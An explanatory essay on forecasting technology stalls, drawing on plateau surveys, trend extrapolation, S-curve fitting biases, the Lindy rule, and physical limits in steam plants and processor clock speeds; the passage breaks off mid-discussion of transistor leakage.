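# Diagnosing in advance whether a technology trend will stall

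## What counts as a stall, and how common are stalls?

A technology stalls when, after years or decades of steady improvement, its progress stops, slows or reverses for a long time. Cars, bridges, power stations and superconductors have all stalled. Stalls matter to governments and firms because they plan around trends, and anyone who orders a fleet of reactors or a chip factory is betting on whether some improvement will continue. Historians, economists and forecasters have collected past cases to explain them and to find out whether anyone could have predicted them.

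### Trends and what they measure

A technology trend is a measure plotted over time. Some measures track performance, such as a car's top speed, and others track unit cost, such as the price of a watt of solar capacity. The two can diverge widely. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares long price histories for three energy technologies. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. The price of coal has fluctuated within a factor of about three for 150 years and shows no trend. Electricity from new American nuclear plants became two to three times as expensive. A kilowatt-hour from a late reactor runs a refrigerator as well as one from an early reactor, so the problem with nuclear power appears in a chart of cost but not in a chart of performance.

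Whether a trend has stalled also depends on whose performance is measured. The frontier is the best performance anyone has achieved on a measure by a given date, as opposed to what most users have. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) use a strict version of the frontier. They count only record-breaking points for a whole field, leaving out the progress of single firms, components and product generations. Typical performance can follow a different course. For example, the average tractor can keep improving for years after the best tractor has stopped, because farmers replace old machines.

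Money, research effort and computing power are inputs, so a chart of them shows how hard people are trying, not what they achieve. Results can stay flat while spending climbs, or go flat because people stopped spending.

### Plateau, slowdown, reversal

A stall takes one of three forms. In a plateau, the measure stops improving. In a slowdown, it keeps improving but markedly more slowly, as the energy of particle accelerators did for about 20 years from 1960. In a reversal, it gets worse, as the cost of nuclear electricity did. There is no agreed length of time after which a break counts as "lasting", and this causes much of the disagreement about particular cases.

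Whether a technology has slowed depends on how it was improving before. Many technologies improve exponentially, meaning by roughly the same percentage every year. The price of solar modules, for example, fell by about 10% a year between 1980 and 2013, halving every six or seven years. Other measures rise linearly, by a fixed amount each year. A speed record that rises by five miles per hour every year gains a smaller percentage each time, so an analyst who expects exponential growth will see a slowdown even though the linear trend hasn't changed.

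The standard picture of a stall is the S-curve, usually modeled as a logistic curve. It rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling, the highest value the measure can reach under current conditions. Growth stops accelerating and begins to slow at the inflection point. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay about people who predict stalls too early, uses the example of an epidemic, in which cases multiply while nearly everyone can still be infected, then growth fades as the virus runs out of people to infect. Early on, an S-curve looks just like an exponential, which makes it easy to misread. Every exponential must end eventually, but we can't infer from this when it will end.

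Singh and colleagues doubt that the S-curve describes whole technologies. They read the literature as showing that progress flattens in components or in the products of single firms, while the field as a whole keeps improving exponentially over the long term, with noise. They point to optical lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, where an apparent levelling-off did not persist. A short stretch of a noisy exponential can look like an S-curve. Whether they are right about the long term depends partly on whether a new technology takes over when an old one stalls, and partly on how much we can infer from a few dozen data points.

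### One skyline, two verdicts

Records for tall structures show how much the identification of a stall can depend on the measure. In 1963 the KVLY-TV mast, a television mast supported by guy wires, reached 628.8 metres. The height record for structures of any kind then barely rose for 46 years, until the Burj Khalifa in Dubai reached 829.8 metres in 2009. These figures come from *Historic trends in structure heights*, part of a collection of technology histories by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop.

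Over those same 46 years, the record for buildings, meaning structures with floors that people occupy, rose by a third, from the Empire State Building's 381 metres in 1963 to Taipei 101's 509 metres by 2004. The building record also had a flat stretch, but at a different time. Chicago's Sears Tower took the record in 1974 at 442 metres, and the Petronas Towers in Kuala Lumpur beat it by only about ten metres in 1998. Nobody built a much taller mast, and the long plateau in the all-structures record ended when a skyscraper surpassed the old ones.

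Neither chart clearly measures engineering ability. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, suspects that many height records were broken mainly because someone had the money and desire to build something large using existing methods. If so, a flat line on either chart may reflect a lack of willing customers more than a limit of the technology.

### Heninger's survey

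Jeffrey Heninger made the broadest informal count of stalls in AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023). Heninger marked where progress stopped in eight series of records, most of them from the AI Impacts collection, and in three series of averages from Devendra Sahal's 1981 book *Patterns of Technological Innovation*.

| Measure | Years covered | Plateaus (start and length) |
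|---|---|---|
| Farm tractors, average fuel efficiency | 1920–1970 | 1940 (30 years, to end of data) |
| Locomotives, average pulling force | 1904–1967 | 1955 (10) |
| Steam power plants, average efficiency | 1920–1970 | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10, to end of data) |
| Highest altitude with people aboard | 1920–2023 | 1935 (16), 1970 (53, to end of data) |
| Land speed record | 1898–1997 | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
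| Tallest structure | 1950–2020 | 1963 (46) |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1910–2020 | 1988 (27) |
| Particle accelerator energy | 1930–2010 | 1935 (5) and 1960 (20), slowdowns only |
| Most intense artificial light | 1936–2010 | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Optical fibre, bandwidth times distance | 1975–2000 | 1985 (5) |
| Longest bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937 (45) |

The eleven series contain 23 periods of progress, which last 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which last 21. Every series has at least one plateau, and about 44% of the years on these charts fall inside one. Plateau lengths vary widely. Four lasted only five years each, while the three longest account for nearly two-fifths of all plateau years.

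The land speed record stalled three times. Until the early 1960s, every record car had an engine that turned its wheels, and by then the record was rising by only 1.8 miles per hour a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* reports a rate of 164 miles per hour a year from the second jet car in 1964 through 1965. The rules also affected the record. When Craig Breedlove drove a jet car at 407 miles per hour in 1963, the run was at first unofficial because the car had three wheels and its engine drove none of them. The governing bodies agreed only in December 1964 to count anything that runs on wheels. Under the old definition, the later part of the trend would look quite different.

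The third plateau ended in 1997, when Andy Green drove a twin-jet car at 763 miles per hour. Heninger's data also end that year. Green's record still stood in August 2026, according to ABC News' *Driver who broke the sound barrier attempts another land speed record* (2026), so there is now a fourth plateau, already longer than any of the first three. Drivers are still trying to break the separate records for diesel, electric and hydrogen cars.

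Bridge builders measure their progress by the main span, the longest stretch between two supports. It is a fairly good measure of technique, since it is easier to buy more spans than longer ones. The George Washington Bridge reached 3,500 feet in 1931 and the Golden Gate Bridge 4,200 feet in 1937. Heninger counts the next 45 years as a plateau, but by 1998 Japan's Akashi Kaikyō Bridge had reached 6,532 feet. Whether this record shows a stall depends heavily on the period examined. From the Golden Gate to the Akashi Kaikyō, the longest span grew by an average of 38 feet a year, slightly faster than the 35 feet a year that AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* gives for the whole period since 1826. Someone who compared only those two bridges would find no stall, though one would have been obvious on a chart in 1975.

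The light series is stranger. Its first plateau began in 1943 with the argon flash, which scientists on the Manhattan Project made by setting off high explosive inside argon gas, so that they could photograph very fast events. The shock heated the gas to around 25,000 kelvin. Light of this kind comes from hot matter, and the only way to make it more intense is to make the matter hotter. The laser, which first worked in 1960, produces light in an orderly way and escapes that constraint. Within 16 years it had raised the record by ten orders of magnitude, and then the record stood still for 19 years. Yet hardly anyone had been trying to raise peak intensity before 1960. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* includes a remark by Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, that the necessary physics was already there by 1930. So the first plateau probably reflects a lack of interest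 at least as much as a difficulty. (The intensities themselves are one researcher's estimates, which nobody else has checked.)

### How much weight the count can bear

Heninger's results reveal little about how often stalls occur, because Heninger did no statistical analysis and only looked for visible changes in the charts. The resulting dates are also uncertain. For superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below some temperature, Heninger starts the plateau in 1988. AI Impacts notes elsewhere that the best material then worked at about 125 kelvin. But slides from a presentation at the National Academies list records from 1993 of 133 kelvin at normal pressure and 164 kelvin under very high pressure. The normal-pressure record held until 2026, when researchers reached 151 kelvin. On that measure, the plateau began five years later than Heninger's and lasted 33 years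 instead of 27.

Three of the 18 plateaus were still running when the data ended, so their lengths are minimums. One of them, which Heninger listed as 53 years long, has since ended after 56 years. On April 6, 2026, the crew of Artemis II travelled 248,655 miles from Earth and passed the distance record that Apollo 13 set in 1970 (NASA, 2026).

The sample is a more serious problem, because AI Impacts did not pick its technologies at random. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) states that the group chose trends that seemed likely to contain sudden leaps, and preferred measures with usable data. A leap stands out most when the progress around it is flat, so trends chosen for their leaps will also tend to contain flat stretches. The survey therefore probably overstates how often an ordinary technology stalls.

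The Second World War also complicates the count. Seven of the plateaus overlap with it, and governments moved engineers and materials to other work during those years. That may account for most of the five-year pause in steam plants from 1943, but it can't account for the 30-year plateau in tractors or the 45-year plateau in bridges.

Most of these charts cannot show one kind of stall, a reversal, because eight of the series track records, and a record can rise or stand still but cannot fall. A reversal shows up only in a measure that can get worse, such as unit cost or the height of the tallest structure still standing. That height did fall over the centuries, as damaged church spires were not replaced.

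The survey still yields a crude base rate, meaning how often something happened in a class of past cases. It has 18 plateaus for about 470 years of progress, or one new plateau for every 26 years in which a technology was improving. That is a little under 4% a year, and the true figure for technologies in general is probably lower, for the reasons above. Farmer and Lafond studied the costs of 53 technologies and also found clear breaks in trend, though they judged these not large or common enough to ruin forecasting. It is safe to conclude from both studies that a flat decade is an ordinary event in the life of a technology, but the 4% figure is much less certain.

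### Six causes

Heninger lists possible explanations without assigning them to particular cases. They include physical limits, the exhaustion of a basic design, research effort that moves elsewhere, regulation, and changes in price, as when cheap fuel removes the reason to build an efficient tractor. The comparison of past stalls in the sections that follow uses a slightly different set of six:

- Physical limits stop a technology when nature sets a ceiling on the measure, as thermodynamics does for the efficiency of steam plants, and engineers get close to it.
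- Buyers stop rewarding improvement once a product does more than most of them can use or will pay for.
- Missing competition leaves a dominant seller with little reason to improve, or leaves a whole industry dependent on the wishes of a single large customer.
- Regulation and safety requirements add work, delay and expense, or forbid an improvement outright.
- Rising complexity makes each further gain need more parts, more coordination and more research than the one before.
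- Cost disease raises the relative cost of labour-intensive work, such as construction, whose productivity grows more slowly than the economy's.

A single stall can have several of these causes. The airspeed record rose through a succession of engine types, beginning with propellers, and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. Astral Codex Ten attributes this both to the last type of engine reaching its limit and to a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop a better one. The limit alone would not have caused the stall. Propellers had also reached a limit, and the record kept rising because somebody paid for the development of jets.

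## Can past data alone show that a stall is coming?

Finding any of these six causes in a real technology takes detailed knowledge of it. It would be much easier to predict a stall from past dates and prices alone. Forecasters who try this usually either extend the trend and estimate the likely error, or fit a curve with a ceiling and look for the bend. Extending the trend works fairly well, but it gives no warning of a break. Fitting a curve with a ceiling should give that warning, but it rarely does until the bend has passed.

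### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Let *y* be the natural logarithm of the cost. Each year it changes by a fixed amount *μ*, the drift, plus a random shock *n*:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. The shocks come from a bell curve with standard deviation *K*, and they accumulate. If a shortage raises the cost this year, next year's fall starts from that higher cost, and the cost has no tendency to return to its old trend line.

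To forecast the cost *τ* years ahead, one adds *τ* times the average past change to the latest value. That average depends only on the first and last prices in the record, however much happened in between. If the record contains *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error of the forecast is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The *τ* term accounts for future shocks, which accumulate over time. The *τ*²/*m* term accounts for error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of extrapolation. A longer record reduces the error in the drift but not the effect of future shocks.

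For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes up to 2013. The table applies the formula to those values, both for that record and for a much shorter one. About two-thirds of outcomes should lie within the given factor of the forecast, above or below.

| Years ahead | Typical error factor, 33 changes on record | Typical error factor, 5 changes on record |
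|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 2.27 |
| 20 | 2.34 | 4.48 |

In the forecast for the 17 years from 2013 to 2030, the logarithm of the price should fall by 17 × 0.10 = 1.7. This multiplies the price by 0.18, taking it from 82 cents a watt to 15 cents. The squared error is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58, so the standard deviation is 0.76. The 95% range is therefore 3 to 67 cents, and the chance that the price would not fall at all is only about 1%.

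This understates the uncertainty, because in real data good and bad years tend to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond allow for such runs, the standard deviation rises to about 1.03 and the 95% range widens to between 2 cents and $1.13. The chance of no fall by 2030 becomes about 5%.

The same numbers show why a stall is hard to recognize while it is happening. Even if the drift never changes, the price should show no net fall in about 13% of five-year periods. Solar prices strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s, and then the decline resumed. Five flat years would therefore be weak evidence of a stall, and strong evidence would come only long after the stall began.

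### How well the trend line did

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by making forecasts from each past date. They used the five latest yearly changes up to that date to estimate the drift and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies when the model allowed for runs of good and bad years. Without that allowance, the squared errors were about twice as large as the model predicted.

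Farmer and Lafond judge from this test that breaks in trend don't ruin forecasting. They didn't model the breaks, but their results include the forecasts affected by them. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there are signs that progress was a little slower than predicted, though few of the series are long enough to check.

The choice of technologies matters more. Farmer and Lafond wanted to study improving technologies, so they began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had shown no statistically significant fall over the whole record. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, so the test omits the most expensive reversal in the collection. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop. Of the 53 that remained, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 book, so it ends before the first oil crisis. The test therefore supports only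 the claim that, among technologies that went on improving, the past rate was a good guide to the future rate.

Time trends are open to the objection that the passage of time doesn't itself make anything cheaper. Under Wright's law, the main alternative, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested this on 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and found that it forecast about as well as a time trend, because cumulative production of most of these goods grew exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by *r* each year and the logarithm of cost changes by *ω* for each unit of that rise, then the logarithm of cost changes by *ωr* a year, which is a time trend.

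Wright's law is more interesting than the time trend for predicting stalls because the two give different forecasts when production growth changes. If sales level off, each doubling of cumulative production takes longer, so the cost should fall more slowly. But the forecaster then has to predict sales. Lafond and colleagues avoided that problem in their tests by using the true future production.

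### Why the ceiling stays hidden

Fitting an S-curve should do what extrapolation can't, which is to put a number on the ceiling and a date on the inflection point. The logistic curve comes from a simple rule for growth:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\,y\left(1-\frac{y}{L}\right), \qquad y(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here *y* is the level, not its logarithm. *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the initial growth rate and *t*₀ is the inflection point, which the curve reaches at half the ceiling. The bracket in the growth rule lowers the growth rate as the level rises. While *y* is small compared with *L*, the bracket is almost 1, so an early S-curve looks like an exponential.

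Suppose that a technology stands at 1 on some scale and that *k* is 10% a year. If the ceiling is 20, the technology is now growing by 9.5% a year. If the ceiling is 200, it is growing by 9.95%. A tenfold difference in the ceiling changes present growth by less than half a percentage point, which the forecaster has to detect despite yearly noise.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) identifies a problem besides noise. The logistic curve assumes that damping builds up steadily from the start, but real processes need not behave that way. The paper describes a curve that doesn't slow until it reaches half its ceiling. Below that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Something like this can happen whenever early users differ from later ones, since sales to enthusiasts may give no indication of how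 many other people will eventually buy.

A computer will still fit a logistic curve to such data, but the fit is biased. It tends to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling close to twice the current level. So anyone who fits an S-curve to a growing series should expect to find that growth is about to slow, whether or not it is. Sandberg and colleagues give peak oil as an example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. World production kept rising, and a growing number of papers announced an imminent peak. Sandberg and colleagues suggest usually treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound.

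Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis ran about 35,000 fits on simulated curves to find out how much data a good fit needs. Their paper, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, reports that the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true value, at 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%. But growth on a logistic curve has already stopped accelerating by the halfway point, so a fit made then can estimate the height of the plateau but is too late to predict the slowdown. Forecasters must also have a fair idea of the ceiling already to know that their data cover half of the curve. Finally, the rule assumes that the process is truly logistic.

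Simpler methods may forecast as well as S-curves. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) forecasts the number of scientific papers in various technical fields. S-curves were mostly about as accurate as ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from recent values and has no ceiling. For a minority of emerging fields, where a forecast would be most useful, the S-curve's errors were about a hundred times larger than ARIMA's.

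### Adoption is a different curve

Most research on S-curves concerns adoption, meaning how many people use a technology or how much of it is installed. Performance curves track how good or cheap the technology is. Adoption has an obvious ceiling, because the number of buyers is limited, but a technology may keep improving for decades after reaching it. Nearly everyone who wants a mobile phone has one, yet phones still get faster. Success in forecasting adoption therefore doesn't show that the same methods can forecast performance.

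Even for adoption, standard fits put the ceiling too low. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated thousands of logistic curves with a known ceiling, cut them off at various stages and fitted what was left. With 5% of the curve visible, the median fitted ceiling was only 0.4 times the true one, and the fitted inflection point was about three years too early. With 30% visible, the fitted ceiling was still too low. Nonlinear least squares, a different fitting method, gave a median of 0.7 times the true ceiling at the 5% stage, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. The fitted growth rate was about right at every stage.

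Wagenvoort uses that last fact to correct the ceiling:

1. Fit the real series in the usual way and keep the estimates of growth rate and noise.
2. Generate many artificial curves with the same growth and noise and a known ceiling, and cut them off at different stages.
3. Fit each of them and record how far short the fitted ceiling falls at each stage.
4. Find the stage that best matches the real series, judging by how far away the fitted inflection point is.
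5. Divide the real series' fitted ceiling by the typical shortfall at that stage, for example by 0.4, and estimate the other values again.

In simulations with little noise, the correction centres the estimates on the true ceiling even when only 5% of the curve is visible, though the middle half of the estimates still ranges from about 0.6 to 1.25 times that ceiling. The correction is less reliable on real data because it assumes that adoption follows the logistic curve and that the noise has a particular form. It also worked less well when Wagenvoort doubled the noise in the simulations, and the noise in the record of solar capacity is about five times the level in the original simulations.

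Another part of the thesis, which Wagenvoort wrote with Lafond, Farmer and Joel Dyer, tests forecasts on real histories. From 1,362 series they selected 120 mature technologies, ranging from canals to mobile phones. In hindsight, a slightly lopsided S-curve, on which growth begins to slow earlier than on the logistic, accounts for 93% of the variation. They then forecast the rest of each history from early points in it. Forecasts made when a technology had reached 5% of its eventual level were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, in some cases up to a century ahead.

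That result is much better than one would expect from the simulations, partly because these forecasts don't rely on a single record. Wagenvoort and colleagues start with a range of plausible growth rates and noise levels, taken from the whole collection, and use the individual record to narrow it. This makes the test a little easier, since the ranges come from the same 120 technologies being forecast. All of these technologies also completed, or nearly completed, an S-curve. If a government or a rival had stopped one's growth halfway, its premature plateau would count as its ceiling.

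### Calling the end of solar growth

Global solar power use is still growing almost exponentially, so its record contains very little information about its ceiling. Wagenvoort's 90% range puts solar at between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual level. The forecast for 2050 runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, with a median of about 80, which is roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today. Wind power's growth has probably begun to slow, and its range for 2050 is far narrower, from 4 to 17 petawatt-hours.

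The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, has nonetheless repeatedly expected solar to level off. Astral Codex Ten recounts that successive editions of the agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed new installations flattening at around their latest level, but each time installations kept growing. (The same essay describes an S-curve fitted to AI capabilities in early 2026 that failed as soon as the next model came out.) Wagenvoort sees biased S-curve fits as an explanation for the agency's errors. Such fits can explain only part of them, because the agency builds its scenarios from energy-system models and policy assumptions, and policies changed.

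Extending the trend could also go badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond compared one of the agency's high-renewables scenarios, in which solar panels supply 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, with a simple extrapolation of solar output. In the extrapolation, solar reached 20% of all energy consumption by 2027. By Wagenvoort's figures, solar supplied 1.9 petawatt-hours in 2024, a little over 2% of the world's useful energy, so reaching 20% by 2027 would take about eightfold growth in three years. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production strays from an exponential path more than cost does, and they gave no error range for this extrapolation. Solar's percentage growth must have slowed, but the plateau that the agency kept projecting never arrived.

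### Progress in single-year steps

All these methods assume fairly smooth progress. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) found that this is a poor assumption for individual components in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, which uses 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two electronics distributors. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they set the frontier at the 99th percentile of the year's products so that one outlier would not move it. They counted a substantial advance whenever the best level so far rose by more than about 26% from one observation to the next. Among 29 hand-picked capabilities, 49 of the 63 episodes of advance lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the total gain on average.

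Years without a substantial advance are normal. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, such advances came in about 11% of the years tested. If they arrived at random at that rate, the chance of a capability going any given five years without one would be more than half. M'Hamdi and Jeong also found no firm evidence that the chance of an advance depends on how long ago the last one came. Several years without an advance in one component's best performance are therefore hardly a sign that a stall is coming.

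M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether the surrounding market gives earlier signals. One forecasting model used four measures of the frontier's history. A richer model added twenty indicators, including manufacturers' market shares, the number of products and the movement of ordinary products below the frontier. They trained both models on earlier years and tested them on each year from 2005 to 2023. The richer model did worse in 15 of the 19 years. Its score was about 0.04 lower on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It was also overconfident. When it put the chance of an advance between 30% and 40%, an advance followed only 10% of the time.

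This gives good reason to doubt that more data of the same kind would reveal what is coming. However, the catalogues contain no sales volumes, and M'Hamdi and Jeong had no measure of what an improvement was worth to buyers. Changes in demand could still give a warning that would not show up in a count of products and manufacturers.

### The Lindy rule

A forecaster who knows only a trend's age can use the Lindy rule, which holds that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. An Astral Codex Ten essay recommends the rule as the default for any process one doesn't understand. The essay dates the current AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and uses the rule to estimate a 22% chance that it will end within the next two years.

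The figure follows from one assumption, that we have come upon the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the trend ends within two years, it will have lasted less than nine years in all, so the first seven make up more than 7/9 of its life. The chance that a random fraction exceeds 7/9 is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. By the same argument, a trend of age *a* has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *b*) of lasting at least another *b* years. For *b* = *a* this is one half, so the median forecast is another seven years. (The average is infinite, because the formula leaves so much room for extremely long lives.)

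This estimate assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment, but people tend to ask whether a trend will end when it has become famous or has just faltered. The starting date is also partly a matter of choice. If the AI trend began in 2017, a date Astral Codex Ten also considers, the estimate falls from 22% to 18%.

The Lindy rule also doesn't use what we know about other trends. The crude base rate from Heninger's survey, one new plateau for every 26 years of progress, implies a risk of about 4% a year, whatever the trend's age. Under the Lindy rule the risk depends entirely on age, and is about 14% a year for a trend seven years old and 2% a year for one that has lasted fifty. An old trend deserves more trust if its age shows that it has survived many threats, but progress can also use up headroom, the ratio between the ceiling and the present level. Fifty years of improvement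 may have brought an engine closer to the best that physics allows, yet its trend would still count as one of the safest under the Lindy rule.

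## When does a physical limit stop a technology?

Physics can sometimes show where a technology's limit lies, which past data rarely do. An engineer can calculate the most energy an engine could extract from its fuel, and a crop scientist the most grain that sunlight could produce in a field. Such calculations can reveal a coming stall before progress slows, but they can also be badly wrong. In the late 1970s, experts on chip manufacturing calculated the smallest feature their machines could ever print, and the industry went on to print features about 40 times smaller with the same basic method. The experts' physics was right, but they also relied on assumptions about lenses and customers that soon stopped being true.

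A law of nature limits every machine that anyone could build, while a design limit applies only to one way of doing a job. For example, the limit on light from hot matter doesn't apply to lasers, which produce light in a different way. A technology reaches an economic limit when the next improvement would cost more than it is worth, so this limit changes with the prices of fuel, materials and labour. People tend to call all three physical limits, partly because physics often explains why the next improvement costs so much.

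### From headroom to years

If a measure grows at a steady rate *g*, its headroom converts into time:

$$\text{years left} = \frac{\ln(\text{headroom})}{g}$$

This is how long exponential growth takes to bring the measure from its present level to the ceiling. For a measure that improves by falling, such as transistor size, headroom is the present value divided by the lowest possible value.

For example, the best American coal plant turned 8% of its fuel's energy into electricity in 1900 and 40% in 1960, according to *A centurial history of technological change and learning curves* (Yeh and Rubin, 2007). That is a fivefold gain in 60 years, so *g* is ln(5)/60, or about 2.7% a year. No plant can produce more energy than it takes in, so the headroom in 1960 was at most 100/40 = 2.5, and the trend could have lasted at most another 34 years. *Forward into the Past* (Gordon, 1992) puts the theoretical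 limit for steam plants at about 48%, which reduces the headroom to 1.2 and the time left to seven years.

Both figures are the latest possible dates, since growth usually slows before it reaches a ceiling. Here the trend broke almost immediately. The best American plants reached only about 40%, and new ones built from the 1980s on reached only 37 or 38%.

Doubling the ceiling in the formula adds one doubling time to the forecast, which is 26 years for the efficiency of coal plants but only 18 months for a technology that doubles every 18 months. A rough estimate of the ceiling is therefore enough to predict when a very fast trend will end, but the forecast for a slow trend depends mainly on which ceiling one picks.

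### Steam plants and the price of hot metal

A steam turbine takes in heat at a high temperature, turns some of it into work and discards the rest at a low temperature. A formula named after the French engineer Sadi Carnot gives the largest share that any such engine can turn into work:

$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

The temperatures are in kelvin, measured from absolute zero. Rivers and the surrounding air set the cold temperature, so engineers raise the limit mainly by making the steam hotter. Yeh and Rubin report that the hottest steam in American plants rose from about 260°C in 1900 to 621°C in the early 1960s. With the cold side at 30°C, this increase raises the Carnot limit from 43% to 66%. The best plants went from achieving less than a fifth of their limit in 1900 to about three-fifths in 1960.

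Steam plants can't reach the Carnot limit, because an engine would have to take in all its heat at the top temperature, and a boiler supplies much of its heat to cooler water. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik's *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) calculates the losses in a typical American design with steam at 538°C. Carnot's formula would allow an efficiency of 63%, but the steam cycle itself allows only about 46%. Hot exhaust gases, friction, pumps and other losses multiply this by roughly 0.7, which leaves 32%. The average efficiency of American coal plants has stayed at 32–34% since about 1960.

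Hotter steam was still the obvious way forward, and the laws of thermodynamics allowed it. But Technics History's *Twilight of the Steam Age, Part 1* (2024) explains that very hot steam creates immense pressure, which iron and steel must contain. For decades metallurgists supplied stronger alloys. In the 1960s many American utilities bought "supercritical" boilers, which operate above about 3,200 pounds per square inch, where water turns to steam without boiling. Manufacturers had also begun to plan each larger, hotter generation before they had any experience running the previous one.

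Boiler tubes then began to fail from fatigue and from creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. Gordon reports that a 100°F rise in temperature between typical units of the 1950s and 1960s made corrosion fifty times as active. Repairs took plants out of service, and the cost of lost output cancelled much of the saving in fuel. Supercritical boilers fell from 63% of new installations in 1970–74 to 6% in 1981–82. Pollution rules later lowered efficiency a little, but Gordon notes that they can't have started the trouble, because it appeared in equipment built in the early 1960s and the main rules date from 1970.

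Improving efficiency became less worthwhile because each additional percentage point saved less fuel. Raising a plant from 8% to 9% efficiency cuts its fuel use by 11%, whereas raising it from 40% to 41% cuts it by 2.4%. McNerney and colleagues conclude that the American average was probably an economic optimum, at which a more efficient plant would have added more to construction costs than it saved in coal.

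Experience abroad supports them. In Europe and Japan, where coal was more expensive, manufacturers kept developing supercritical boilers, and by the 1990s their best plants were 42–44% efficient. A coal unit in Karlsruhe, Germany, reached 47.5%, according to GE's *Supercritical Thinking* (2016). This isn't strictly comparable with the American figures, because European engineers usually count a fuel's energy in a way that makes efficiency look a couple of points higher. Combined-cycle plants are more efficient still. They burn gas in a turbine, at temperatures far above those of any steam boiler, and use the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000* puts the efficiency of modern combined-cycle plants above 60%.

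The American plateau that began around 1960 had mostly economic causes. A forecaster using only the Carnot formula would have predicted that the trend could continue for up to 19 more years. A forecaster who also estimated the cost of raising the temperature another 50 degrees might have come much closer.

### Clock speed and the voltage that stopped falling

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. From the late 1980s to 2002, clock speeds doubled nearly every 18 months. In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, forecast speeds of 30 gigahertz (30 billion steps a second) by 2010. Intel released a 3.8-gigahertz processor in November 2004. Ten years later, no standard commercial processor had doubled that speed, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*.

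The cause was heat. Each time a transistor switches, it moves electric charge, and the power this consumes is roughly

$$P = C V^2 f$$

where *C* is the capacitance (how much charge the circuit holds per volt), *V* the supply voltage and *f* the frequency, or clock speed. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard showed why smaller transistors need not make a chip hotter. Suppose that every dimension of a transistor halves, and the voltage with it. The capacitance also halves, and the transistor can switch twice as fast. Its power becomes ½ × ¼ × 2, or a quarter of what it was. Four such transistors fit where one did before, so each square millimetre of chip gives off the same heat as before, while doing far more work. If the voltage stays where it was, each transistor uses as much power as the old one, and the heat per square millimetre quadruples.

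Chipmakers never followed Dennard's rules exactly. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, covers 790 processors from four decades. From Intel's 386 in 1985 to the Pentium 4, features became 16 times smaller, but the voltage fell only about fourfold. Clock speed rose 200-fold, much faster than the transistors themselves improved, because designers divided each instruction into more and shorter steps. These changes should have raised the heat per square millimetre about 200-fold. Designers held the increase to a little over 32-fold with power-saving techniques, such as switching off idle parts of the circuit, but further savings of that kind then ran out.

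By then the voltage had nearly stopped falling, for a reason already given in Dennard's paper. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. Below the threshold some current still leaks through, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier that should block them. The leakage depends exponentially on the threshold divided by the thermal voltage, *kT/q*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *q* the charge of an electron. At room temperature *kT/q* is about 26 millivolts, however small the transistor. Even in an ideal transistor, each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold increases the leakage tenfold. But if designers lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, the transistor switches more slowly.

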